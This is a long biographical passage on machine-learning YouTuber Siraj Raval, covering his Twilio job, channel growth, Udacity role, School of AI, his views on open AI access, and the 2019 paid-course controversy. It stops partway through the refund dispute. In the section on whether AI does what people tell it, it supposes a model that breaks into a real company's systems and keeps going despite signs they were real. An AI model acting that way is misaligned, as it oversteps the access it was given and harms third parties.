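# Siraj Raval's career as a developer and machine learning YouTuber

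## Columbia, first programming jobs and Twilio

Siraj Raval is an American programmer who became one of the most watched teachers of machine learning on YouTube between 2016 and 2019, with nearly 700,000 subscribers. His career is controversial mainly because of two events in 2019. He had to refund hundreds of students on an online course, and he published a paper that turned out to contain plagiarism, as the science journalist Dan Garisto wrote in *YouTube science videos are riddled with scams, plagiarism, and misinformation*. Raval apologised, but by then critics had begun to ask what qualified him to teach the subject.

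Machine learning is programming in which a computer learns a task from data instead of following rules written by hand. A developer educator is an employee in developer relations who teaches programmers outside the company to use its software. A repository is a project's folder of code. Programmers usually publish repositories on the site GitHub, often with a README file that describes the project and credits its sources.

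### From finance to programming

The fullest account of Raval's early career is his own, in *Data Scientist & YouTuber Siraj Raval*, an episode of the self-development podcast The Lavendaire Lifestyle. His channel was about a year old at the time, so the interview dates from late 2016 or the first half of 2017. He went to Columbia University in New York at eighteen to study finance and planned to become an investment banker. After Columbia suspended him for a semester in his first year, he travelled around Europe, staying with strangers for free. One of his hosts was Alex MacCaw, a programmer who, as Raval tells it, went on to write "the book" on JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Raval credits MacCaw with showing him that work could do good as well as make money, and with turning him towards computer science.

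He gave a different starting point in an interview around 2019 with FloydHub, a company that rented out computing power for machine learning. He said he got into artificial intelligence as a student, when he read an article about the PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, and went to work in Columbia's robotics lab. The two accounts are compatible, since one explains his move to computer science and the other an interest within it. The lab was the closest he came to artificial intelligence before YouTube, but he did not say what he worked on there or for how long, and much of robotics is mechanics and hand-written control code without machine learning.

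He moved from New York to San Francisco, where he says he did both contract work and full-time jobs. He applied for jobs as an iOS engineer, making iPhone apps, but companies kept turning him down. He explained on The Lavendaire Lifestyle that he did not care about the work and interviewers could see it on his face.

He did have experience of that kind of programming. O'Reilly's *Siraj raval*, the technical publisher's author page for him, credits him with several iOS apps, including one for Meetup, a site where people organise local groups. In *The curse of being Big on the Internet*, Vicki Boykis (2019) found links to iOS projects on an early version of his website, where he called himself a "software developer". So he was failing to get hired for the work he had done most, and the only explanation for this is his own.

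Most of the independent account of these years comes from Boykis, a data scientist in Philadelphia who writes a newsletter about the technology industry. In October 2019 she read Raval's LinkedIn page and found that he had left Columbia in 2012, or 2013 at the latest, and had spent about a year each at a robotics firm in New York, Meetup, CBS Interactive (her text has "CSB") and Twilio. None of the four was a data science job. Raval had good reason to list any machine learning job he had held, since he was building an audience in that field, though people write their own LinkedIn pages and can leave things out, especially contract work.

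### Eight months at Twilio

Twilio sells software that lets other companies' apps make phone calls and send text messages. Its customers are programmers, so it has to teach them how to use it. In the conference talk *How Twilio leveled-up developer training with TwilioQuest*, Andrew Baker (2019), then the company's director of developer education, recalled that Kevin Whinnery and Jarod Reyes founded a documentation and education team around 2014. Both had been "evangelists", staff who promote the software to programmers. Baker became the team's first outside hire in 2015 and said the idea of developer education was new to him. The team Raval joined was therefore small, young and still working out what its job was.

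Raval says he applied to be a developer educator because he was fed up with rejections, and discovered that it was the role he was best at. He told The Lavendaire Lifestyle that his boss at Twilio showed him that explaining technology was a craft in its own right, and a rare skill that would matter more as technology spread. According to *Artificial Intelligence with Led Fridman*, a listener's notes published by davidsnotes, Raval later told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he had set out on YouTube to win "the hearts and minds of developers", an aim he had picked up at Twilio.

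Raval thought he could practise the craft on YouTube. He began making videos in Twilio's conference rooms after hours, with lights and an improvised green screen. He remembers a caretaker asking what he was doing there at midnight on a Saturday.

Twilio fired him after eight months, and he gives two reasons. The first is that the channel was hurting his performance. The company had warned him to concentrate on his work, and he says he tried, but he loved making the videos. The second is that he had pressed his managers to produce more videos for developers. He says his boss and his boss's boss both told him that developers did not watch videos, and they wanted someone who would concentrate on writing. They also did not let him speak at a conference where his colleagues spoke, because they did not think he was a good enough public speaker. Friends then urged him to get a job at Google, but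 he continued with the channel instead.

Raval, who won the argument, told this story to a friendly host while his audience was growing fast, and there is no account from Twilio to compare it with. Still, the first reason reflects poorly on him, which makes it easier to believe, and he told the host that he had stayed on professional terms with people at the company.

What Twilio was publishing allows a limited check of the second reason. *Android Chat App in 5 Min* (2016), a script he posted to GitHub on 25 February 2016 under his username, llSourcell, opens with him introducing himself as "a developer educator at Twilio". It is a plain walk-through of a messaging app for Android phones. He shows the finished app, then explains each piece of code in a sentence or two, in the order in which a user would meet it, from the login screen to the list of chat channels to the message window. He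 closes by sending viewers to the repository and the documentation. The script has none of the jokes and raps of his later videos, but in it he already promises a whole program in five minutes and explains existing code instead of writing it in front of the viewer.

Other people at Twilio were also working in video that spring. Two posts under Raval's name on the company's blog are short notices for colleagues' live coding sessions on Twitch. *Masking Phone Numbers and Calls with Python* (2016) announces one by Matt Makai, and *Building an Interactive Answering Machine with JavaScript and Node.js* announces one by Eddie Zaneski. Reyes, who had co-founded the education team, published a "Video Tutorial" of his own in the same week of March 2016, judging by the order of posts on the blog. Whatever Raval's managers told him, the company as a whole acted as though at least some developers watched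 videos.

Raval says, however, that he asked to make more videos, and the record fits this part of his account better. The education team's large project at the time was a set of written tutorials. Twilio's *Tutorials* (2016), an announcement of 21 March, introduced 109 annotated walk-throughs of sample applications, which 21 developers had worked on over a year and a half. It argued that tutorials should explain through the code itself, with notes beside each important chunk. A manager who had just put that much work into text might well have wanted an educator who concentrated on writing.

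The five posts listed on Raval's Twilio author page also help to date the job. Plushcap's *November 2015 Summaries* (2015), an index of company blogs, dates the earliest, a tutorial for an Android calling app, to 5 November 2015. The latest, the notice for Makai's session, is from 25 March 2016. If he was on the staff on both dates and stayed for eight months in all, Twilio dismissed him between late March and early July 2016. That is consistent with the "about a year" that Boykis read on LinkedIn, if that figure was rounded up.

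Five signed posts is a small output, and four of them appeared within a single week. This only weakly supports the company's complaint about his performance, because much of an education team's work goes into unsigned documentation. All five posts are about phone calls and text messages, and none covers machine learning.

### The dispute over his credentials

By 21 August 2016, five months after the last of those posts, a machine learning podcast was introducing him as an authority. TWIML's *How to Build Confidence as an ML Developer with Siraj Raval* (2016) called him a "machine learning hacker and teacher", which fairly described his work at the time. O'Reilly, which published his book *Decentralized Applications* (2016) that July, called him an entrepreneur and a developer of "dapps", apps that run on a shared network of computers, as Bitcoin does, instead of on one company's servers.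 Neither described him as a data scientist, a person who uses statistics and programming to draw conclusions from data, usually for an employer.

That title came soon afterwards. The host of The Lavendaire Lifestyle read out a biography that began "data scientist, best-selling author, and YouTube star", and Boykis found that most of the podcasts and blogs that interviewed him used the same words. The wording most likely came from a biography Raval supplied, though nobody has shown that he wrote it. The machine learning podcast TWIML's guest page, *Siraj Raval*, lists him as "Founder & Chief Data Scientist" of School of AI, the online school he later set up. Since he founded and directed the school, that title is no evidence that anyone else had judged him fit for it.

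In an article first published in the science magazine Undark in 2020, Garisto objected that Raval "claimed to be a data scientist" but had never graduated and had little industry experience. These three points are not equally strong. Raval did not answer the magazine's requests for comment.

Raval left Columbia without a degree. "I never graduated from Columbia, i'm a college dropout," he wrote on Twitter on 7 April 2019, in a post that Boykis reproduces, and he argued that employers would come to value self-directed learning more and degrees less. He wrote this more than five months before his first public apology over the course, so his critics did not uncover a secret. He had been less clear about two years earlier on The Lavendaire Lifestyle, where he said only that he "spent a couple years" at Columbia, which a listener could take either way. The lack of a degree is weak evidence about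 whether someone can teach programming, since many competent programmers don't have one.

The description "little industry experience" is accurate for data science, judging by everything Boykis found, but harsh for programming in general, because Raval had spent three or four years at companies that paid him to write code or explain it. FloydHub's interview slightly overstated his engineering experience when it said he had "worked as a software engineer" at Twilio and Meetup. By his own description, both at the time and later, he was a teacher at Twilio. The two jobs overlap, because Twilio's written tutorials were complete working applications that someone had to build, but an engineer is responsible for the product and an educator for whether outsiders understand it.

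Boykis is the more careful critic on the remaining word, "claimed". She sees nothing wrong with a programmer with three years' experience making tutorials on a subject he has never worked in. She has done it herself, and thinks more people near the start of their careers should, because they remember what confuses a beginner. She objects that Raval presented himself from early on as someone who would teach his viewers when, in her view, he was learning alongside them. He gave no credentials, interviewers never asked him to clarify, and he never corrected them. Boykis herself had taken him for "a serious data professional" because of the polish of his videos and the amount of code in his GitHub repositories. He admitted in 2019 that some of that code was other people's work.

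She overstates her case on one point, because the host of The Lavendaire Lifestyle did ask him what he had studied, what jobs he had held, and whether he already knew the material he taught or learned it for the videos. He answered all three questions. He said that in the channel's early days he studied a subject each week and explained it the same week, but that he had recently made about ten videos without any research, using what he had learned over the year. The host had introduced him as a data scientist a few minutes earlier, and he did not dispute the description.

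## How the YouTube channel grew, 2016 to 2019

Raval opened his YouTube account on 2 January 2016, according to vidIQ's *Siraj Raval Estadísticas del canal de YouTube* (2025). He was already at Twilio, where he filmed his first videos, so he could have recorded something before then. He first called the channel Sirajology and later gave it his own name. He told FloydHub that his first video was an introduction to Bitcoin.

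His O'Reilly book on decentralised applications, which came out that July, grew out of the same interest. A technical book takes months to write and edit, so O'Reilly had probably signed him before he had much of an audience. He used the book to call himself a "best-selling author", but the podcasts and course materials that repeated the phrase included no sales figures. In October 2019, the technology news site The Next Web mentioned the book's "damning reviews" on Amazon in a report on him.

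Machine learning soon became the channel's main subject. In August 2016 TWIML was already recommending two of his machine learning series, "Machine Learning for Hackers" and "Fresh Machine Learning". By the end of 2017 he was getting more than a million views a month, according to *Udacity’s 2017*, a review of the year by Class Central, a site that follows online courses. *When ‘Growth Hacks’ Meets ‘Growing Pain’*, published by Towards Data Science on 28 September 2019, gives his subscriber count as 692,000, an average gain of about 15,000 a month since he opened the account.

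The channel has grown little since. vidIQ counted 775,000 subscribers in April 2025, a gain of about 1,250 a month, and CreatorDB's *@SirajRaval* (2026) counted 770,000 in August 2026. The slowdown followed the disputes of autumn 2019, but the counts are too far apart to show whether it started before them.

### From plain coding to raps

Raval published a video every week in the first year. He told The Lavendaire Lifestyle that the early ones were "just me coding", and that he kept adding things to avoid getting bored. He added skits first, then produced introductions, and finally raps about technical subjects such as dimensionality reduction, which means reducing many measurements to a few. He had been most afraid of the raps, and he says the channel took off when he started them. He also streamed live, monthly at first and then weekly, which he found exhausting.

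Raval's videos opened with "Hello world!", the phrase a beginner's first program traditionally prints, and mixed an explanation of the code with memes, clips and often a short rap. He told FloydHub that each video took him 40 hours from research to final edit, and that he made them on a MacBook with ordinary software.

The figure of 40 hours per video is hard to reconcile with his later schedule. By October 2019 he was aiming for two videos a week, according to his tweet reproduced by The Next Web. That would have taken 80 hours a week. Yet he told FloydHub that he never worked on Saturdays, and in another interview, quoted by Boykis, he described working about six hours a day at a shared office. Perhaps only the elaborate videos took 40 hours, or he had learned to work faster. When he apologised for the Neural Qubit paper, he blamed the two-a-week schedule and promised to slow down.

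Raval chose what to put in his videos partly by closely watching audience retention, the share of viewers still watching at each point in a video, according to an article in the online magazine The Startup that Boykis quotes. He concluded that jokes, memes and pop culture references mattered a lot, so he followed big entertainment channels such as PewDiePie's and looked for ways to connect artificial intelligence to whatever young viewers found funny that week. He wanted a million subscribers. In the 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, as davidsnotes summarises it, he advised new YouTubers to try their craziest ideas, look at the data and adjust.

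According to the same notes, he also told Fridman that he felt enslaved to YouTube's recommendation algorithm. He believed that if he published less often, he would stop gaining new subscribers through it. He thought this was partly why so many leading YouTubers were burning out.

YouTube's algorithm brought Raval viewers who had not gone looking for him. Boykis kept seeing his videos in her recommendations. A Reddit user wrote in July 2017 that he had looked up lectures on backpropagation, the method a neural network uses to learn from its errors, and that YouTube "for some reason" went on to play Raval. Raval may therefore give his raps too much credit, though they could still have helped if they kept people watching and the algorithm favoured videos that did.

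### What five minutes leaves out

One of his most popular videos is "TensorFlow in 5 Minutes". TensorFlow is free software from Google for building neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple calculations. The programmer defines the layers and supplies examples, and the software adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its answers. Five minutes is enough time to explain what TensorFlow is for and walk through a short finished program, but not for viewers to write and debug their own.

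In 2017, Raval fronted Udacity's online Deep Learning Foundations Nanodegree. One of its first students, a developer with 20 years' experience, described the course in *My experience with Udacity Deep Learning Foundations Nanodegree*, published in Towards Data Science. The student needed four months at eight to twelve hours a week, or well over a hundred hours. Students first built simple networks by hand, without TensorFlow, to see what it would later do for them. They then used it in projects such as sorting images and generating television scripts, and reviewers commented on each one.

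Raval's explanation of deep learning on The Lavendaire Lifestyle shows how he condensed a subject. He told the host to imagine coding a baseball game. In ordinary programming, you write out every step, first the field, then the rules, then the players. In deep learning, he said, you name the outcome and give a few loose rules, such as a big map and ten players, and the computer learns the steps.

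Raval was right to contrast writing steps with learning them, and that is the main thing a newcomer needs. But the rest of his answer is misleading. Developers in 2017 trained a neural network by giving it thousands of examples, measuring how wrong its answers were and correcting it a little at a time, not by telling it to have ten players. Raval left out the examples and the correction, which are most of what a student of deep learning works on. The host got closer when she asked whether the computer learned "through experience", and he agreed. He was speaking off the cuff on a self-development podcast, so it would be unfair to judge his answer as a lesson.

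### The Udacity course

In January 2017 Udacity, which sells online courses in technical subjects, launched "Siraj Raval's Deep Learning Nanodegree Foundation Program", a 17-week introduction that cost $399 and ended in a certificate. Udacity called Raval an "exclusive partner, expert curriculum contributor, and co-host".

Raval told The Lavendaire Lifestyle that he turned Udacity down when its chief executive first approached him on Twitter, because he wanted to concentrate on his channel and did not want to become "Udacity's Siraj". The chief executive persisted and offered him a meeting with Sebastian Thrun, who had founded Udacity and Google X, Google's laboratory for long-range projects. Raval agreed once Udacity offered to put his name in the title and let him post his videos free on his own channel, with students paying for the accompanying material. Only Raval has described these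 talks, but the title and the free videos support his account of the terms.

He was less accurate about who made the course. He said that Udacity's staff provided written material to go with his videos, and that he never told them what the next video would cover, so they saw it when everyone else did and then rushed to write matching homework. But Udacity's *Siraj Raval's Deep Learning Nanodegree Foundation Program Student Handbook* lists four other instructors. One was Ian Goodfellow, who taught the lesson on his own invention, generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete and one learns to produce convincing images. The student who wrote for Towards Data Science regarded another, Mat Leonard, as the main instructor. Each week Udacity released one or two lessons, and Raval added a short video and a live session.

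That student disliked Raval's videos and gave up on them, but still finished the course and thought it well worth the money. The student also acknowledged that "a LOT of people" loved the videos. The course could therefore work without them, at least for an experienced developer, though one such case can't show how much they helped beginners.

His name may have mattered more to enrolment. Udacity reported that nearly 6,000 people joined the first class, which would have brought in about $2.4 million if they all paid the launch price. But Udacity also advertised the course heavily, and the podcast's host came across it on Facebook, so the enrolment figure can't show how many people joined because of him.

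Udacity also understated the workload at the launch, telling students to expect three to four hours a week. The Udacity handbook lists eight to twelve hours, and a higher price of $599. The handbook is also relevant to the dispute over Raval's credentials, because it repeats the biography that podcasts used, but in the first person, beginning "I'm a Data Scientist". Udacity's staff may have drafted the line, but Udacity presented it to paying students as his own words.

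His part in the course soon shrank. After enrolment passed 10,000, Udacity announced a revised version with Thrun, Goodfellow and Andrew Trask, the author of an introductory book on deep learning, as featured instructors. Raval became "resident program evangelist" and was to interview experts for a student-only video series. By the end of 2017 Udacity had taken his name off the course without giving a reason, though Class Central found he was still listed among the instructors.

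### Famous admirers

Other well-known people and companies gave Raval attention in these years, though some of it is better documented than the rest. He took part in YouTube NextUp, a week-long training camp for video makers in Los Angeles. The host of The Lavendaire Lifestyle met him there, so his own account is not the only evidence that he attended. He also spoke at the TNW 2017 conference, where The Next Web later wrote that he "breathlessly ranted about killer robots". In October 2019 he interviewed Vinod Khosla, the investor who co-founded Sun Microsystems, for his channel, weeks after students had begun demanding refunds for his course.

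Raval said that Elon Musk had shared one of his videos on Twitter. The technology news site The Register also reported that Musk had shared Raval's work, in an article that Boykis quotes. On the podcast, Raval said that Musk was watching his videos and was "a fan", which he inferred from how often Musk talked about artificial intelligence. The Register also reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of the artificial intelligence company DeepMind, had praised Raval's work, but the passage Boykis quotes doesn't include Hassabis's words.

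Raval told the podcast that DJ Patil, then the White House's chief data scientist, had emailed to ask him for a video for data.gov, the US government's site for public data. Raval said he agreed but never heard back, and he is the only source for this story.

Boykis thinks these endorsements did real harm because they gave him credibility with people who could not judge the material for themselves. Raval advertised Musk's support on his website in 2017, but sharing a video takes little effort. An invitation to speak or a place at a camp for video makers is better evidence that someone can hold an audience than that their lessons are accurate. Udacity's judgement should count for more, since it was putting him in front of paying students, and it surrounded him with other teachers.

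### Do short, entertaining lessons teach?

Raval's style is edutainment, which aims to teach using the methods of entertainment. He told The Lavendaire Lifestyle that he would rap, dance or sing to draw attention to himself and so to artificial intelligence. He wanted everybody to have access to the technology, not just one powerful company. His videos were free and made a forbidding subject look fun. Even Boykis, who thought them thin, remembered how unusual it was in 2016 to find funny, well-made videos about machine learning, and she welcomes anything that makes a jargon-heavy field easier to enter.

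He also said that teaching is the best way to learn, which explains how the channel benefited him. This approach helps viewers only if a recent learner explains things better than an expert. Boykis thinks that is often true of beginners' problems, but she argues that Raval couldn't keep learning in public with 700,000 followers the way someone with 50 can.

The Reddit user of July 2017, who had studied the field, had a more specific complaint. The user wrote that Raval addressed his viewers as beginners but then overwhelmed them with advanced material and rushed through the explanations. The user could follow the videos and had found them correct so far, but could not see whom they were useful for. Others in the thread preferred his short videos to his long ones. One said that Raval was good for beginners but had no insight of his own, and that he had read out the reasoning behind some code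 from a second screen. Some also accused him of using other people's tutorials without credit. Raval replied to one of the critics, "Yup, getting better at the math, thanks for the feedback."

A YouTuber known as Coffee Break, who criticises popular science videos, objected to the format. "You can't learn TensorFlow in five minutes," he told Garisto, but the promise attracts viewers because everyone would like to, and competitors then promise it in four minutes, then three. He thinks such videos often aim to make people "feel smart" without showing them how to work through a problem themselves. Gordon Carlson, who teaches communication studies at Fort Hays State University, calls this "infotainment", which passes on facts whether or not anyone understands them.

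The label fits Raval only in part, because he usually gave viewers code they could download, run and change rather than just a list of facts. But a viewer can run a finished program without understanding the code. Garisto's article presents Khan Academy, a free online school, as the alternative because its lessons go step by step and build on earlier ones. Raval admired it too, and called its founder the original "edutuber" when he spoke to FloydHub.

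According to davidsnotes, Raval told Fridman that most of the early feedback was negative and that it hurt, but he carried on because he wanted people to understand how important the technology was. That is a good reason to publish, but it doesn't answer the complaint that viewers came away understanding little.

Nobody seems to have tested whether Raval's viewers learned from his videos. Asheley Landrum, who studies science communication at Texas Tech University, told Garisto that science videos on YouTube, other than those about health, were still understudied. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, about nine in ten American adults who used YouTube valued it for learning, but people can enjoy a lesson and overestimate how much they learned. A fair test would give one group of beginners Raval's videos and another a written tutorial, then ask both to build something unaided. Raval could not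 judge how much viewers learned from the retention figures he relied on, because they only measured how many people were still watching.

Raval told FloydHub that he started School of AI to give his audience "a better learning experience" than YouTube, with a full course structure.

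## School of AI and his views on artificial intelligence

School of AI combined free online courses with a worldwide network of local volunteer groups. Raval doesn't seem to have published a founding date, but AI Today Podcast's *Interview with Siraj Raval* (2018) introduced it as "his new School of AI" on 11 April 2018. Its legal form is also unclear. When FloydHub's interviewer asked how its mission differed from that of "non-profits like Khan Academy", Raval replied that his school concentrated on artificial intelligence, but didn't say whether it was a non-profit. The School of AI (TSAI), an Indian company, is a separate organisation.

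Boykis attributes the school to several years of constant praise for Raval from people who knew less about the subject than he did. Raval gave a more generous reason in August 2018, when he tweeted that certain people had given him opportunities to succeed and that he was now "paying it forward to the world".

### Courses, deans and values

The school's mission was "to offer a world-class AI education to anyone on Earth for free". Raval told FloydHub that he had completed two courses the previous year, one on decentralised apps and one on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The second was almost certainly Move 37, a free course named after a famous move in the board game Go. Raval didn't write all of its code. The GitHub user colinskow published the coding demos in the repository *move37*, which other users have copied 115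 times to work on themselves.

The local groups depended on their deans, volunteers who organised meetings and often taught at them. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists one dean's teaching materials, which he began publishing in September 2018 and last changed less than four weeks later. School of AI Kochi, in the Indian state of Kerala, hoped to make its city "dense with AI developers by 2020". The group in northern Virginia, now called NOVA AI Academy, welcomed anyone "willing to either learn or teach". With entry that open, the quality of teaching must have varied a good deal between cities.

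The Virginia group's page also lists the school's seven values:

- Embrace the Weird
- Inspire and Educate
- Data Driven Optimism
- Rapid Experimentation
- Be Frugal
- Choose Love, not Fear
- Draw the Owl

Raval's motto, "Draw the Owl", was also a company value at Twilio, where it meant working things out without instructions. The phrase comes from an internet joke about a drawing lesson that goes from two circles straight to a finished owl. Raval's critics complained that his lessons skipped steps in much the same way.

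He explained two of the other values to FloydHub. "Choose Love" meant that people who build artificial intelligence should care about improving other people's lives. "Embrace the Weird" meant welcoming what is strange and different, which he called "the mindset of future humans".

### How many students?

In the FloydHub interview from around 2019, Raval said the school had about 520,000 students and about 800 deans in 400 cities and more than 130 countries. Nobody outside the school seems to have checked these figures.

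The 520,000 "students" probably included Raval's YouTube subscribers. He gave that total in the same sentence in which he called his YouTube following one of the school's "distribution channels". For Your Innovation's episode *How Siraj Raval Built One of the Most Popular AI Channels* (4 March 2019) credited him with half a million subscribers, nearly the same number. If the students were a separate group, a school that was new in April 2018 had enrolled about as many people as his channel had attracted in three years.

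The local groups can't easily account for the total either. If 520,000 students were spread over 400 cities, each city would average 1,300. The Princeton School of AI has 1,120 members on Meetup, and the Virginia group has 229, even though it combines two earlier groups. Two American groups are a small sample, and their membership may have changed since 2019. But joining a Meetup group is free and quick, so even these numbers probably exceed the attendance at any meeting.

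Raval's figures for deans and cities are easier to believe because they work out to only two volunteers per city. The groups were also real. Those in Kochi, Princeton and Virginia had their own pages, and a Meetup event page repeats the school's mission statement.

Raval wanted the school to become an accredited university, according to davidsnotes' summary of his interview with Lex Fridman, which podm8 dates to 28 May 2019. The school, an open network of volunteers, was a long way from accreditation, which requires an outside body to examine a university's teaching and standards. Seven weeks before the interview, Raval had tweeted that degrees would be valued less and less. He could still have wanted to offer them to students whose employers asked for them, but he doesn't seem to have explained how the two ideas fitted together.

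### What became of the groups

At least two groups continued after their connection with Raval ended. The Princeton group announced that it was resuming activities after the COVID-19 pandemic in partnership with the community Humanitarian AI, and its page no longer mentions him. The Virginia group renamed itself NOVA AI Academy and now plans workshops and projects as well as talks. It attributed the change to the growth of artificial intelligence. Its page still includes the old description, in which a dean calls himself "part of Siraj Raval's team".

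It is hard to tell how much the 2019 disputes over Raval's paid course and his paper damaged the network, because no former dean appears to have published an account of leaving. The pandemic stopped face-to-face meetings a few months later, so groups that became inactive in 2020 could have done so for either reason.

### The case for giving everyone access

Before the school existed, Raval explained why he wanted to teach artificial intelligence to everybody on *The Lavendaire Lifestyle*, in late 2016 or the first half of 2017. The host found the idea of computers that learn "kind of creepy", and Raval blamed films such as *The Terminator* for that impression. "The AI just does what we tell it to do," he said, so an apocalypse would come only "if someone bad gets in control of this power". He wanted to "democratize" the technology so that it did not belong to one company, which he declined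 to name.

His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Artificial intelligence will be powerful enough to do great good or great harm.
2. It does what people tell it to do.
3. The danger therefore comes from bad people who control it.
4. They are most dangerous when few others have the technology, because nobody can stop them.
5. Everyone should therefore have access to it, and teaching is a way to provide that.

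Raval's conclusion depends on the fourth step, which he did not state. Without it, giving more people a dangerous tool would only increase the number of bad people who have one.

School of AI gave people access to knowledge, and the software for building neural networks was already free. Large companies also have an advantage in data and computing power, which a free course can't provide. The school could help people find work, start businesses or judge what companies told them, but it could do little to reduce one company's control over the most powerful systems.

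Raval told The Lavendaire Lifestyle that the goal was for artificial intelligence "to be smarter than all of us" so that it could solve problems people had given up on. His example was climate change, where he thought a computer might draw on data that nobody had considered and find an answer that seemed obvious afterwards. He later told FloydHub that one of his favourite student projects was a paper on using reinforcement learning to cut carbon dioxide emissions. Better analysis could help, but much of the difficulty with climate change lies in getting governments and companies to pay for solutions they already know about, and a new solution would also need their agreement.

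In the FloydHub interview, Raval was asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He answered that he had begun studying quantum mechanics and was no longer so certain that anyone could replicate consciousness, though he hoped it was possible. He preferred human enhancement: "I would rather use AI to make ourselves super-intelligent." He was excited by gene editing and by devices that connect the brain to a computer, and said he wanted such a device himself so that he could be "100x smarter, more empathetic, more capable".

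Raval's doubt about machine consciousness doesn't settle the question he was asked, because a machine could outperform people at science or hacking without being conscious. Its benefits and dangers would depend on what it could do.

In May 2019 he told Fridman that he was most excited by "alien" thinking. His example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played a 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move looked like a mistake to human experts but turned out to be strong. Raval said the move went against more than 2,000 years of human theory. He hoped to combine that kind of reasoning with human intelligence to get something greater than the sum of its parts. The video's published outline also lists just over two minutes on the "existential threat of AI", but davidsnotes records none of his answer.

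### Does it do what people tell it?

Move 37 does not fit well with Raval's earlier claim that artificial intelligence just does what people tell it. DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo the goal of winning, and it pursued that goal, but nobody told it to play that move. Raval admired the move because no person would have thought of it. A surprising method is harmless in a board game like Go, where the program can only place stones. A system that can send emails or run commands on other computers has many more ways to reach a goal, and its owners may not want all of them.

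They may also be unable to predict which it will choose. Russell (2023), a computer scientist, told a US Senate subcommittee that nobody knows the internal principles on which many current systems operate, including large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. He said this opacity causes "severe problems for safety and regulation". Developers can test such a system, but they can't inspect its workings to confirm that it will follow instructions in a situation they never tried.

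Suppose a company tests a model's hacking skills by telling it to break into a simulated network, but a faulty setup connects the model to the internet. The model might then break into another company's systems and continue despite signs that they were real.

Raval could fairly reply that people had asked for a break-in and made the mistake with the connection. That would explain how the trouble began, but it wouldn't make his claim true, since nobody had told the model to attack a real company.

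Raval could better reply that a system that misbehaves is dangerous in one company's hands too, and that outsiders who examine it may find faults its makers missed. This is a good reason to give researchers access, but a weaker reason to give everybody a copy, because each additional user might connect it to the wrong network.

### Does wide access arm bad people?

Raval worried about a bad person gaining control of artificial intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared that worry but reached the opposite conclusion, that developers should share less as the technology advanced. In a passage quoted by Willison, he argued that if artificial intelligence suddenly began to improve very fast and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, publishing everything would make it easy for "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He still considered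 openness the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment.

The essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published by the teaching and research group fast.ai, gives the reasoning that Raval left out. It warns that rules concentrating AI in a few hands are themselves dangerous, because large differences in power have historically led to violence and the subjection of whole societies. It also argues that wider participation brings in more kinds of expertise to spot and counter threats, as it has in computer security. It favours regulating high-risk uses of AI.

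The comparison with computer security works when defenders can fix a weakness before many attackers exploit it. It works less well for irreversible harms, where a single attacker may need to succeed only once. How open access should be therefore depends on what a particular system can do. School of AI mostly offered free machine learning lessons, which pose little risk by this standard. Releasing a very capable model for anyone to download is a much harder case.

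The technology industry is still divided over such releases. *Choose Your Fighter* (Dellinger, 2026) describes the argument that followed the release of Kimi K3, a powerful open-source model from China. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that excellent open-source models "should be used" wherever they came from, while the television host Jim Cramer distrusted anything Chinese. Huang's view is close to Raval's, although Nvidia also sells more chips when more people run models.

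### Did his views change?

Raval faced a similar dispute in 2023, when he released DoctorGPT, a free language model for medical advice that he later renamed Doctor Dignity. The user britneymuller reported the model as dangerous on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and wrote in a post titled *Ethical issue(s)* that it "could cause people to die".

Raval defended it as "an idea whose time has come". He wrote that half the world's people lacked access to medical advice, and that misdiagnosis killed an estimated 40,000 to 80,000 people a year. He admitted the model was not as good as a human doctor, but wanted it to improve in the open, where anyone could inspect the model, its data and its code. He also asked medical, legal and policy experts to help.

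After a Hugging Face employee asked Raval to describe the model's intended and unintended uses, he agreed to add a disclaimer. His README on Ecosyste.ms now includes a warning that taking the model's advice seriously "could result in serious injury or even death". In the thread, he gave "too many potential liabilities" as his reason and said he hoped to remove the warning within "the next few months or years".

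This was a real concession, because a well-meaning patient could be harmed by trusting a poor answer, even with no bad person involved and no machine disobeying its instructions. He could also do little more by then than warn everyone who had the model, since one supporter in the thread had already saved copies and thought many others had too.

His remedy, however, was the same as in 2017. The project's stated mission was "to provide everyone their own private doctor", and he still expected openness to make the technology safer. He doesn't appear to have commented publicly on regulating artificial intelligence between 2023 and 2026, or to have revisited his claim that it just does what people tell it.

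## The 2019 course and paper, and his work since

School of AI's lessons were free, but in the summer of 2019 Raval began selling a ten-week course, Make Money with Machine Learning, for $199. It offered weekly video lectures, quizzes and reading on how to earn money from machine learning in fields such as finance, agriculture and healthcare. Raval promised to take no more than 500 students but enrolled more than 1,200. The main account of the dispute that followed is The Register's first report, from late September, which Boykis quotes at length.

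### Make Money with Machine Learning

Students found out the size of the class by accident. According to Plagiarism Today's *Why Siraj Raval’s Plagiarism is the Future of Plagiarism*, two people who had signed up together noticed that they had separate invitations to Slack, the course's chat service. Whoever set up the separate groups probably knew that the class had passed 500, but the students weren't told. The split itself may have had an innocent reason, since 1,200 people in one chat would be hard to follow.

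The 1,200 students paid $199 each, for a total of $238,800. If Raval had kept to the cap of 500 students, he would have taken in $99,500, so exceeding it brought in another $139,300. By the time of The Register's first report, at least 250 students had received refunds. These totaled at least $49,750 and left Raval with at most $189,050 before costs.

Ray Phan, a senior computer-vision engineer at the software company Hover, told The Register that the lectures were confusing and contained mistakes. He also said the projects were too simple to be useful in real work and that Raval was absent and unsupportive. The Next Web wrote that much of the technical material was obsolete and that Raval never provided the contact time he had promised.

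In *Course Feedback*, a case for refunds, one student explained in more detail what the course lacked. Raval evidently expected beginners, since he explained what a web app was in the second week. Yet the projects required Python, JavaScript and several other tools that he had not listed as prerequisites, and he often did not supply the code he showed on screen. The lessons on making money were even less thorough. Raval told students they could take a project and "put it behind a paywall", but by the third week he had not shown them how to set up a product that charged customers.

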